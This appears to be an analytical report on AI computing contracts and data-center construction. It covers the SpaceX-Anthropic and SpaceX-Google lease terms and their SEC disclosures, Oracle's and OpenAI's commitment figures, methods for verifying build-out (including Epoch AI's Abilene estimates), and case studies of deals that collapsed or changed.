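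On May 28 Musk described the deal on X as "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. In another post, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he explained that he "thought we might need the compute back at some point".

Four days after the "180 day" post, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the condition that either side could give 90 days' notice to end the deal only "after the initial three-month period". SpaceX also put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across two Colossus sites, up from the 220,000 at one site that Anthropic had announced.

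Read literally, Musk's post means 180 days and then another 90, or about nine months. The amended filing means three months and then 90 days, or about six months. Musk probably meant that 180 days was the total minimum. The filing is safer to rely on because errors in a registration statement carry strict liability.

Anthropic's figures were much larger. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, reports that Anthropic's draft IPO papers in September gave a maximum of $84.5 billion. When Anthropic published its registration statement on October 26, the maximum was $120.5 billion.

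| Date in 2026 | Who described the deal | Price | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Anthropic | Not given | Not given |
| May 20 | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| May 28 | Musk | Not given | 180 days, then 90 days' notice |
| June 1 | SpaceX | Same as May 20 | 90 days' notice after three months |
| September | Anthropic, in draft | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
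| October 26 | Anthropic | Up to $120.5 billion; about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Most of the mismatch comes from amendments. Anthropic wrote in October that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX since May, so the June and October figures come from different contracts. The notice period stayed at 90 days, but the companies moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

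### Why SpaceX did not file the contracts

On May 29 the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic as an exhibit. SpaceX's lawyers replied on June 1 that the agreement was ordinary business, and that a company need not file such a contract unless it is substantially dependent on it. SpaceX said it was not substantially dependent on the agreement because, if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences", which it called inconsistent with substantial dependence.

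Cape Fear Advisors began following the contracts in June in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026), and disputed SpaceX's answer in a July note in the same series. Anthropic's fee came to about $15 billion a year, while SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors argued that a company could not treat the same contracts as central when selling shares and as ordinary when deciding what to file.

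SpaceX's answer was still reasonable on the facts in June. Dependence is about what happens if the customer leaves, and computing capacity was scarce enough that another customer would probably have rented the chips. But to justify not filing the contracts, SpaceX had to stress how easily Anthropic could leave them, which undercut the $45 billion headline. An investor who accepts that argument should not count on three years of payments.

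*Post-mortem*, a review by Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), found that the SEC released its letters with SpaceX on July 13, 31 days after the company's shares began trading, so the first investors could not read them. The SEC staff made 56 comments in their first letter, against an average of 22 in a recent sample of IPOs, so one question about an exhibit was not a sign that they suspected anything. The company's reply is the useful part for an observer because it may explain how firm the company thinks a contract is.

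### What Anthropic owed under the June terms

The headline sum is the monthly rate multiplied by the number of months. At $1.25 billion a month, the 35 months from July 2026 through May 2029 come to $43.75 billion. Adding May and June 2026 at the full rate brings the total to $46.25 billion over 37 months, which is slightly too high because Anthropic paid less in those two months.

Anthropic's binding commitment was at most about $7.5 billion, roughly a sixth of the headline figure. If it had given notice as soon as it could, it would have paid for the initial three months and the 90 days after them, which is about six months at a full rate of $1.25 billion a month. The actual total would have been lower because two of those months were at a reduced fee, which SpaceX did not publish.

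Other published minimums were either too high or too low. IT之家 wrote that Anthropic would have to pay at least $42.5 billion, which is 34 months at the full rate and ignores the option to end the deal early. In June and July, Cape Fear Advisors put the most Anthropic could owe at about $3.8 billion, counting only the 90 days of notice. That matched the May 20 registration statement, but the June 1 amendment added a clause that doubles the minimum. Readers who rely on the first version of a filing can miss such changes.

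### What "Customer B" paid

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since its final prospectus of June 12, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In August, SpaceX replaced the "three-month period" with an initial period that is generally "a number of months", which would fit almost any contract. It filed ten Forms 8-K by the end of October but reported a material definitive agreement in only one, for its purchase of the software company Cursor. So SpaceX gave no direct notice that its contracts with Anthropic had more than doubled in value.

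SpaceX's accounts, reported on October 22, gave indirect evidence of what Anthropic was paying. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue from July to September, or about $5.03 billion. Three months at the June rate would have cost Anthropic $3.75 billion, so anyone who guessed that Customer B was Anthropic could see that it was paying a third more than the published contract required. Anthropic's registration statement explained the difference on October 26.

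Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic. Anthropic's amended registration statement of November 2 supports this, as it lists $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the same quarter, about half of the company's total computing and infrastructure expense. Cape Fear Advisors, which noticed the match, stresses that neither company's filing connects the two figures. The identification is still fairly safe, because few companies spend $5 billion a quarter on short-term computing.

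The percentages also give an estimate of the reduced fee. Customer B supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 24.2% over nine months. SpaceX's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, before there was a contract. Together, these figures imply that Customer B paid roughly $1.5 billion for May and June, compared with $2.5 billion at the full rate. That would put the minimum under the June terms nearer $6.5 billion than $7.5 billion. This estimate assumes that SpaceX's recorded revenue equals the fees it charged, which accounting rules do not guarantee.

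### Why the October minimum is a range

An outsider can only set bounds on the minimum under the October terms. Anthropic did not publish the fees for the months before full delivery, which it expected in December, or how the $3.1 billion a month divides between the two agreements, which end at different times. If nearly all of it belongs to the first agreement and the initial period ends at the start of January, Anthropic could stop paying at the beginning of April. If nearly all of it belongs to the second and the initial period lasts to the end of March, Anthropic would have to pay until the end of June.

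| Billions of dollars | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2026 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Estimate from Customer B's share of revenue |
| July to September 2026 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Customer B's payments |
| October to December 2026 | 5.0 | 9.3 | Previous quarter's pace, or the full rate |
| 2027, until the earliest exit | 9.3 | 18.6 | Three or six months at the full rate |
| Total | 20.8 | 34.4 | |

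The true figure is probably well inside this range, since each agreement presumably covers a substantial part of the capacity. Late delivery by SpaceX could lower the figure. The minimum is between 17% and 29% of the $120.5 billion maximum, so the firm share has probably grown since June, and the firm sum has at least tripled.

The end date is uncertain too. Forlini reported that the capacity runs "through 2029", and Anthropic gave terms "extending into 2029". At $3.1 billion a month, and with the payments estimated above, the full $120.5 billion would last until about October or November 2029. Either the agreements now run past May 2029, the end date in the June version, or the "up to" total includes about $15 billion that Anthropic doesn't expect to spend.

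SpaceX's reasons for not filing the contracts look a little weaker on these terms, because Customer B supplies a third of the company's revenue and can't leave as soon. The reasons still have some force, because a third is far below the 71% that Microsoft supplied to CoreWeave, and SpaceX could rent the chips to somebody else.

It is hard to predict whether Anthropic will pay much more than the minimum. Anthropic wrote that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and that it plans to replace its short-term computing with multi-year capacity. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity first. But much of the replacement capacity depends on suppliers who still need financing, and if they are late, Anthropic may have to stay in the deal. SpaceX could also end the deal and take the chips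 back for its own models. The easy exit has not made the deal fragile so far, since either company could have given notice in August under the June terms, and they agreed to a bigger contract instead.

### Google's agreement with SpaceX

On June 5, a week before its IPO, SpaceX signed a similar contract with Google. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) gave the terms as $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment. Over those 33 months, the payments would total about $30.4 billion.

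Either side can give 90 days' notice of termination after December 31, 2026. If Google gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay for six months, October through March, or about $5.5 billion. That binding amount is 18% of the headline figure, close to the binding share in Anthropic's June contract.

Even this $5.5 billion depended on SpaceX providing the agreed number of GPUs by September 30. According to the filing, as quoted by Virginia Business, if SpaceX was still short a month later, Google could "immediately terminate the agreement" or accept the GPUs provided and pay proportionately less. For example, if SpaceX delivered only 88,000 of the 110,000 GPUs, Google could leave and pay nothing further, or stay and pay 80% of the fee, which is $736 million a month. Over six months, that would come to $4.4 billion.

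The two SpaceX contracts also differ in unit price. Google's fee works out at about $8,400 per GPU per month, more than twice Anthropic's fee of roughly $3,800 in June. The most likely explanation is that Google is getting newer, faster chips, though the fees also cover other equipment. This difference makes either contract an unreliable basis for estimating the price of the other.

The deadline looked achievable because SpaceX had 117 days from signing and, according to its prospectus, had once brought a cluster at Colossus II online in 91. Cape Fear Advisors argued that the chips were not yet running in June, since a seller with idle GPUs would not have waited until October to charge the full fee.

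Little public evidence shows whether SpaceX met the condition. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. But that quarter ended on the day of the deadline, before the full fee began, and Customer B accounted for about two-thirds of the revenue. SpaceX's October 22 report also came before the extra month ended. The absence of an announced failure doesn't show that the condition was met. If Google did leave, SpaceX might not have to file a Form 8-K, provided it treats this contract as ordinary business too.

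Later accounts should help, though the 2026 annual report may not list Google as a major customer. Google's full fees for October to December would be $2.76 billion, which is likely to be less than a tenth of SpaceX's 2026 revenue, since SpaceX had revenue of about $27 billion in the first nine months. In the first quarter of 2027, the same fees would be well over a tenth of revenue, unless SpaceX's revenue has nearly doubled by then. If that quarter's report shows no new large customer, something has probably gone wrong with the delivery or the contract.

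### Oracle's backlog and a private buyer

The comparison is harder when only the seller files accounts. Oracle reported remaining performance obligations of $455 billion at the end of August 2025, up $317 billion in three months. The next day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, mostly starting in 2027. Oracle had not named the customer, but few other buyers could have accounted for a rise of that size. Two weeks later OpenAI itself valued the partnership at over $300 billion.

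By the end of November 2025, Oracle's backlog had reached $523 billion. If it included the whole OpenAI contract, a single private company accounted for about 57% of it. Microsoft was more open about its own exposure, telling investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion in commercial remaining performance obligations, or roughly $281 billion.

Both backlogs consist of contracts, but once a seller judges that a customer will probably pay, it counts the full amount without discounting for the risk that the customer runs out of money. Oracle's contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, while OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue grows several times over or investors and lenders keep supplying the difference.

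If OpenAI paid for three years and then could not continue, Oracle would have received about $180 billion. It would have a claim for damages on the other $120 billion, but a claim against an insolvent company may be worth very little. Oracle would still owe its own landlords, because most of its $248 billion of lease commitments run at least three times as long as the OpenAI contract.

Oracle could try to rent the buildings to someone else, but it would probably face the loss when demand was weak, as Nvidia would with its Ohio guarantee.

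How reliable a contract's revenue is depends on the customer's ability to pay as well as its right to leave. Anthropic can leave its SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, but its $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments would more than cover the whole contract. OpenAI seems to have a weaker right to leave its Oracle contract and less certain means to pay. For the next year or so, Anthropic's contract may well be the safer source of revenue, even though it is easier to end.

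### OpenAI's changing total

OpenAI's statements about its own spending are even harder to check. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years". In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030.

The two figures differ by $800 billion, but they cover different periods. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion over the first five. The February figure is about 30% below that. But data center spending tends to rise over time, so the first five years would get less than an even share even if the plan hadn't changed. The totals alone don't show whether OpenAI cut its plans or quoted the nearer part of much the same plan.

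More than half of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in "commitments" appears to have been intentions rather than contracts. By November 2025, the contracts that OpenAI and its suppliers had announced, or that the press had reported, included $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft, $38 billion with Amazon and up to $22.4 billion with CoreWeave. These add up to about $610 billion. OpenAI published no breakdown of the $1.4 trillion, but it is difficult to reach that figure without counting plans such as the Nvidia letter of intent and the Broadcom term sheet.

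A later figure, from AIStockWire's ledger of signed computing deals, is closer to the contracts. In 2026, the ledger attributed 89% of $1.57 trillion to OpenAI and Anthropic together. Subtracting the $671.5 billion it counted for Anthropic leaves about $725 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI probably owes less than that, because the ledger includes maximum amounts.

A public registration statement from OpenAI would replace most of these estimates, so an observer should search EDGAR for one before doing this arithmetic. OpenAI may have filed even if the search finds nothing, because companies can submit drafts confidentially. SpaceX sent the SEC its first draft on March 30, 2026, and its registration statement became public seven weeks later.

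## Checking whether the computing capacity is being built

A contract to rent computing capacity is worth little if nobody builds the data center. Filings seldom reveal how far construction has progressed, but a data center needs land, permits, a power supply and cooling equipment, and outsiders can find records of most of these. The records show whether a company has spent enough to make stopping expensive and whether its stated opening date is still possible, but not whether a promise is legally binding.

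### The records a project leaves

Projects usually leave these records in roughly this order, although the stages overlap.

| Record | Who publishes it | How firm a commitment it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase or lease | Land registries; the company | Weak, since the company can resell or sublet | Developers secure sites before they have a customer |
| Planning and air-quality permits | Local councils; state environment agencies | Weak to moderate, since a permit allows building but rarely requires it | A permit may cover phases that nobody builds |
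| Grid connection | Utilities and grid operators, often only as totals | Very weak for a request; fairly strong for a signed and paid-for agreement | Developers may request power in several places for one project |
| Construction finance | Lenders; securities filings | Strong once the borrower can draw the money | The headline may include money that depends on milestones |
| Building work | Satellite image companies | Strong, and stronger as spending grows | Work may have started on one building of ten |
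| Cooling equipment | The same companies, at high resolution | Strong | Chillers can stand ready months before the chips run |
| Chip delivery | The chips' owner or user | Very strong | The first racks may be a small part of the order |
| Power switched on | The operator; drone operators with thermal cameras | The capacity exists | Only one building may be running |

Companies building large AI sites spend most of the money late, on servers and networking. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks these sites. Its *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing at about $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A company with finished buildings but no chips has therefore spent only about a third of the total.

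Requests to connect to the grid are probably the least reliable record. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large users, mostly data centers, although demand on its grid has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, classed 311 gigawatts of data-center requests as phantom demand. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts. Speculative requests slowed after Texas began asking developers to prove control of a site and pay at least $100,000 for a study. An observer should therefore look for a signed connection agreement with a date, and give a place in the queue almost no weight.

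Some developers plan to avoid the queue by building their own gas plants, but those plans are often speculative too. By mid-2026, Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power projects, had counted 189 gigawatts of gas capacity planned at US data centers, about twice the total six months earlier. Its researcher Jenny Martos said it was "nearly impossible" to guess which proposals had a real chance, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026).

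A permit application is weaker evidence than a permit. In November 2025, the developer of a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico applied to run two gas plants. Each application listed nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the level that triggers a stricter review. State officials found the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle, which will own the campus's chips, withdrew the applications in April 2026 and proposed fuel cells instead, but those need a gas pipeline that federal regulators had not approved. In June, Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the campus to get its first power in 2029.

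The sum in a finance headline may not be the amount the funder is providing. The UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* describes a public fund's backing for a Scottish developer's plan. The £300 million is the cost of the plan, so a reader still has to find out how much the fund is providing.

Satellite images of cooling equipment can show whether a data center is on schedule. DataOne was building a data center in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, and aimed for 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. In September, one of its executives said that the first 50-megawatt building was almost ready. Images from mid-December showed workers still installing half of that building's chillers, so only about 25 megawatts, a quarter of the target, could have been running. Knuhtsen and colleagues still considered the construction very fast by industry standards.

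### IT power, site power and grid capacity

Companies measure data centers in megawatts or gigawatts, but often don't specify what they are measuring. IT power is the power the computing equipment needs. Total site power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Grid capacity is how much power the utility can deliver to the site. It can be lower than total site power if the owner has generators, or higher if the owner plans to expand.

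OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. By Epoch AI's figures, each has about 103 megawatts of IT power and 147 megawatts of total site power, so the campus has about 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,176 megawatts in total. Suppose the utility could supply only 600 megawatts. That would run four buildings (588 megawatts), and the other four would need on-site generators. The owner could then truthfully call the campus a 0.6, 0.8 or 1.2 gigawatt site, depending on whether it counted grid supply, IT power or total site power. Cleanview, an energy-data company, describes a similar arrangement at the real campus, where gas turbines may provide the main power until the grid connection reaches full capacity.

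Comparing one site's IT power with another's total site power produces an error of 20% to 40% or more. Public sources list a second OpenAI campus nearby, in Shackelford County, at both 1.4 gigawatts, which is its IT power, and 2 gigawatts.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, and sometimes by searching satellite images for freshly cleared land. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when the land was cleared and the roof was built. To count the fans, Epoch buys images that show details of 30 centimeters or less.

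It then converts the cooling equipment into power. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and its number of fans. The calculation has two steps:

- IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead
- Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The overhead corrects for heat from equipment other than the computers, such as power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total site power to IT power at full load. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

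At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Using its model, Epoch estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Since cooling capacity lies between IT power and total site power, the building's IT power is probably between about 175 megawatts (210.5 ÷ 1.2) and 210 megawatts.

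Epoch checks its estimates against permits and company statements. An air-quality permit lists a site's backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the biggest sites. If Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip, and it trusts the result more than an estimate from the cooling method. For Abilene, six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

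Epoch estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare, its cooling model gave 77% to 118% of that number. The model is probably somewhat less accurate than this range suggests, because Epoch had adjusted it using the same cases. Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch treated air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as evaporative towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

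Epoch estimates that its database covers about 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It adds a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a good chance of being completed, so readers can't use the database to calculate how many announced projects fail.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest operating site in the database in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic overtook it in October, and led Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* in November with about 1,037 megawatts. It is uncertain which site is larger, because an error of up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put Colossus 2 anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

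But the error is small compared with the capacity announced. Nvidia and OpenAI's letter of intent covered at least 10 gigawatts, which equals more than ten sites the size of Colossus 2 if the companies meant IT power. If they meant total site power, it still equals seven or eight such sites at a PUE of 1.4. OpenAI's plans with Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD add up to 26 gigawatts, which would cost nearly $1 trillion at Epoch's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

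### The Abilene site

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan with Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Builders had begun clearing land in Abilene in May 2024, so the announcement described a project already under way.

Baxtel's *OpenAI* describes a chain of contracts at the site. Crusoe, a data-center developer, built eight buildings on a campus owned by Lancium and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI. OpenAI owns none of the real estate. The leased buildings total 824 megawatts of IT power, which is the right measure of contracted capacity. OpenAI had also planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts of total power but dropped that plan by April 2026.

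The table compares what the companies had promised or scheduled with what was running. It draws mostly on the dated record in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Promised or scheduled | Running (IT power) | Share of leased capacity | Evidence for what was running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2025 | $500 billion across all Stargate sites | 0 MW | 0% | Buildings under construction |
| Sept. 30, 2025 | First phase, two buildings, "live" | 103 MW | 12.5% | Images show one finished building |
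| Dec. 24, 2025 | Second building due | 206 MW | 25% | State filing; images three weeks later |
| Mar. 24, 2026 | Fourth building due | 206 MW | 25% | Two more buildings look complete, with few cars outside |
| May 23, 2026 | No new date | 412 MW | 50% | Epoch's estimate |
| Sept. 10, 2026 | No date for the last two buildings | 618 MW | 75% | Oracle's statement to investors |
| Nov. 1, 2026 | Same | 824 MW | 100% | Epoch's estimate |

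When Crusoe used the word "live" in September 2025, it was accurate for part of the first phase, but readers could easily take it to cover more. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) also counted buildings as running too early. On April 17, 2026, it put the running capacity at 0.6 gigawatts of total power because four buildings looked finished from above. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which meant only two buildings were running, and Epoch AI halved its figure. Epoch AI's usual error of 1.4 applies to how much power a building can use, not to when it is switched on. A precise statement from the company is often better evidence of that date than a photograph.

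The 618 megawatts in September is therefore the firmest recent number. Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, and 618 is exactly six times 103. The full 824 megawatts is an inference. In late July, the most recent images showed the last four buildings roofed but not fitted out. Epoch judged that Building 8 looked in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Building 3 opened, so it expected Building 8 to open in early November. But Epoch now dates Building 3's opening to late May, which makes the gap eight months and moves Building 8 to late November. The campus was probably complete, or close to it, by early December.

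The contractors have largely delivered on the Abilene contract, with the fourth building about two months late. Stargate as a whole is much less advanced. Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts of total power is about 13% of the more than 9 gigawatts planned at seven US sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, none of the Shackelford campus's 1,400 megawatts of IT power was online in July 2026.

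The companies and the analysts disagree about whether Shackelford is late. SynMax, which sells satellite-based forecasts, found that only one of ten buildings showed progress in April and thought delivery in 2027 was more realistic than in 2026. OpenAI answered that its construction was "on schedule", and Oracle said the same of each site it was developing for OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* (2026). Part of the dispute may be about what the deadline covers. Tom's Hardware gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the whole campus, while Epoch applies that date only to the developer's first building. Before calling a project late, an observer should check which phase the date covers and whether "delivery" means an empty building or running computers.

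### How much capacity arrives on time

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* is one of the few published tests that start from a fixed list of projects. The list came from a partner's database as of September 8, 2025, and covered 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that were expected to open by June 30, 2026. The paper reports that half of that capacity, 5.5 gigawatts, opened on time. Projects missing from the list made up for most of the shortfall, so about 10 gigawatts opened across the whole market. The list's total was therefore quite a good prediction of the market total, even though half the capacity on the list didn't open on time.

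SynMax also compared the promised opening dates with how long similar buildings had taken. Twelve projects had promised to open before the earliest date SynMax considered realistic, and eleven of them missed their promised dates. The sample is small and SynMax was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because large data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. A site due to open in six months that still has no foundations will almost certainly be late.

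Other estimates vary with the sample:

- Sightline Climate (2026), which tracks 777 data centers above 50 megawatts, found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was delayed. For 2026 it counted at least 16 gigawatts due, with only about 5 under construction.
- SynMax's satellite data, as the *Financial Times* reported in April 2026, suggested that nearly 40% of US projects were at risk of missing their dates.
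- Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) summarizes a white paper with the financial firm Marex. Marex also funded the research and serves clients who trade the commodities that data centers use.

Sightline expected 30% to 50% of large data centers due in 2026 to be late, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026). Some news outlets turned this into a claim that half of US data centers would be delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list is full of early projects that nobody should have expected in 2026. They say that just two of the largest cloud companies were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves, and that SemiAnalysis had changed its own forecasts for 2026 by only about 1% to 5% in six months. Their objection to the sample is a good one, but a stable forecast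 can still be wrong, and most of the data behind SemiAnalysis's forecasts is available only to paying clients.

These findings are mostly compatible. Announced projects often slip, but those with equipment on order and walls going up slip much less. So for any single announcement, the stage of construction is a better guide than an industry average. The developer's record also matters. According to Data Center Richness, Aurora Energy Research counted 277 gigawatts of planned data centers, including 145 gigawatts from companies that had never operated one.

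### The Loughton site in Britain

In January 2025 Nscale, the British cloud company that later made conditional promises to Anthropic, announced plans to invest $2.5 billion in UK data centers (Nscale, 2025). It said it had bought a site in Loughton, Essex, which would open in the last quarter of 2026 with 50 megawatts of capacity and room to grow to 90.

In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Nscale announced that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" for the Loughton site. Nscale now expected the site's 23,040 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2027. In the same release, Nscale said only that OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 chips under a separate plan, Stargate UK. The Loughton figures were consistent with each other. Crusoe disclosed about 50,000 chips in each 103-megawatt building at Abilene, and at that ratio 23,040 chips would need about 47 megawatts.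 Nscale called the planned site the UK's largest AI supercomputer, but it would have only about a twentieth of the IT power of Colossus 2.

When the *Guardian* investigated in March 2026, the site was still a scaffolding yard. The data center had received outline planning approval in 2024, but the town council wanted a new application because Nscale had changed the design, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. The council also asked for evidence that the local grid could cope. BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign* reports that the government's investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the council in support of the project.

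The power supply turned out to be the larger obstacle. UK Power Networks, the local grid operator, told Nscale that it could not provide enough electricity until the early 2030s. InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar report, adds that 315 British data centers were waiting for connections in June 2026. National Grid, which runs the long-distance network in England and Wales, responded that it was working with other operators to speed up connections where possible. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Microsoft withdrew from the project in October and declined to comment. Nscale replied that it remained committed to Loughton, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

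According to The Next Web (2026), the *Guardian* also reported in July that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project. This is weaker evidence than the scaffolding, because OpenAI had promised only to explore renting chips there, and a prospective tenant can reasonably leave early site visits to the developer. At Loughton, Nscale had announced an opening date without full planning approval or a grid connection large enough for its plans. Anyone could have looked up the planning status on the day of the announcement, but the grid problem would have been harder to discover until UK Power Networks' answer became public.

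At least one other British project is further along. SynMax's *UK data center delays are coming* found that an 80-megawatt expansion in Newport, Wales, was on track for August 2026, but called it "the exception, not the rule". Its developer cleared the land in 2023 and put up the first structures in 2024.

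## How announced deals have come apart

When Microsoft withdrew from Loughton, Nscale said it would carry on, so the same event ended one company's plan and only held up another's. News reports tend to call any such setback a collapse. Sorting deals into four outcomes is more informative:

- Canceled: the parties drop the deal and put nothing in its place.
- Reduced: the parties go ahead with a smaller amount, as when Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI instead of up to $100 billion.
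- Replaced: another deal takes over, on new terms or with a new party.
- Delayed: the deal stands, but its date moves.

The right label for an outcome can depend on which party's deal is being described. In April 2026 Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 Nvidia chips from Nscale at Narvik, in northern Norway, on a site originally intended for OpenAI. OpenAI had held talks with Nscale but never concluded an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's plan was canceled, Nscale found a different customer, and a count of data centers would have stayed the same.

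### General Motors and Nikola

The oldest of the five cases here comes from the car industry and began with a signed contract. On September 8, 2020, General Motors (GM) and Nikola, a startup developing electric and hydrogen trucks, announced that GM would receive $2 billion of new Nikola shares, an 11% stake. GM would pay in services instead of cash, by engineering and building Nikola's Badger pickup and giving the startup access to GM's parts. Nikola expected to save more than $5 billion, most of it over ten years.

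General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2020) reported the deal under Item 8.01, the heading that does not show whether a contract exists. Nikola's own filing, as quoted by Wccftech (2020), was clearer because it described a signed subscription agreement, which is a contract to issue shares to a particular buyer. The companies expected to close the deal by September 30, and either could terminate it if it had not closed by December 3.

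Two days after the announcement, a report accused Nikola of fraud, according to Bulk Transporter's *General Motors, Nikola renegotiate after fraud allegations against startup* (2020). Resignations and news of a federal inquiry followed, and the deal had not closed by September 30. On November 30, three days before either side could leave the deal, General Motors announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding to replace it. GM would supply hydrogen fuel cells for Nikola's heavy trucks, but it would not take a stake or build the Badger, which Nikola scrapped.

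The companies had thus replaced a binding contract with a memorandum that had no legal force. Nikola's shareholders lost the most, as the stock fell 21% when trading opened, according to the Associated Press' *GM walks away from stake in electric vehicle maker Nikola* (2020). GM had no cash to recover because it had never been due to put any in. The public learned of the memorandum on the day the companies signed it, but anyone who had noted the September 30 date could have seen two months earlier that something was wrong.

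### CoreWeave and Core Scientific

On July 7, 2025, CoreWeave signed an agreement to buy Core Scientific, a data-center company, for about $9.0 billion in CoreWeave shares. Both boards had approved the deal, but it still needed approval from regulators and Core Scientific's shareholders, among other conditions. The shareholders would receive 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of their own (CoreWeave, 2025). Because this ratio was fixed, the offer's value rose and fell with CoreWeave's share price.

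Proxy advisers, firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, said CoreWeave's offer undervalued Core Scientific. The offer failed to win enough shareholder votes on October 30, and Core Scientific terminated the agreement the same day. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2025) reported the termination under Item 1.02, the heading for terminated contracts, which made it public right away.

Core Scientific's duty to merge depended on the shareholder vote, and the agreement allowed it to leave if the vote failed. It therefore had not broken its contract, and CoreWeave had no claim for the value of the lost merger. CoreWeave's filing also mentions no termination fee, and the company would have had to disclose a material one. The two companies' existing commercial partnership continued.

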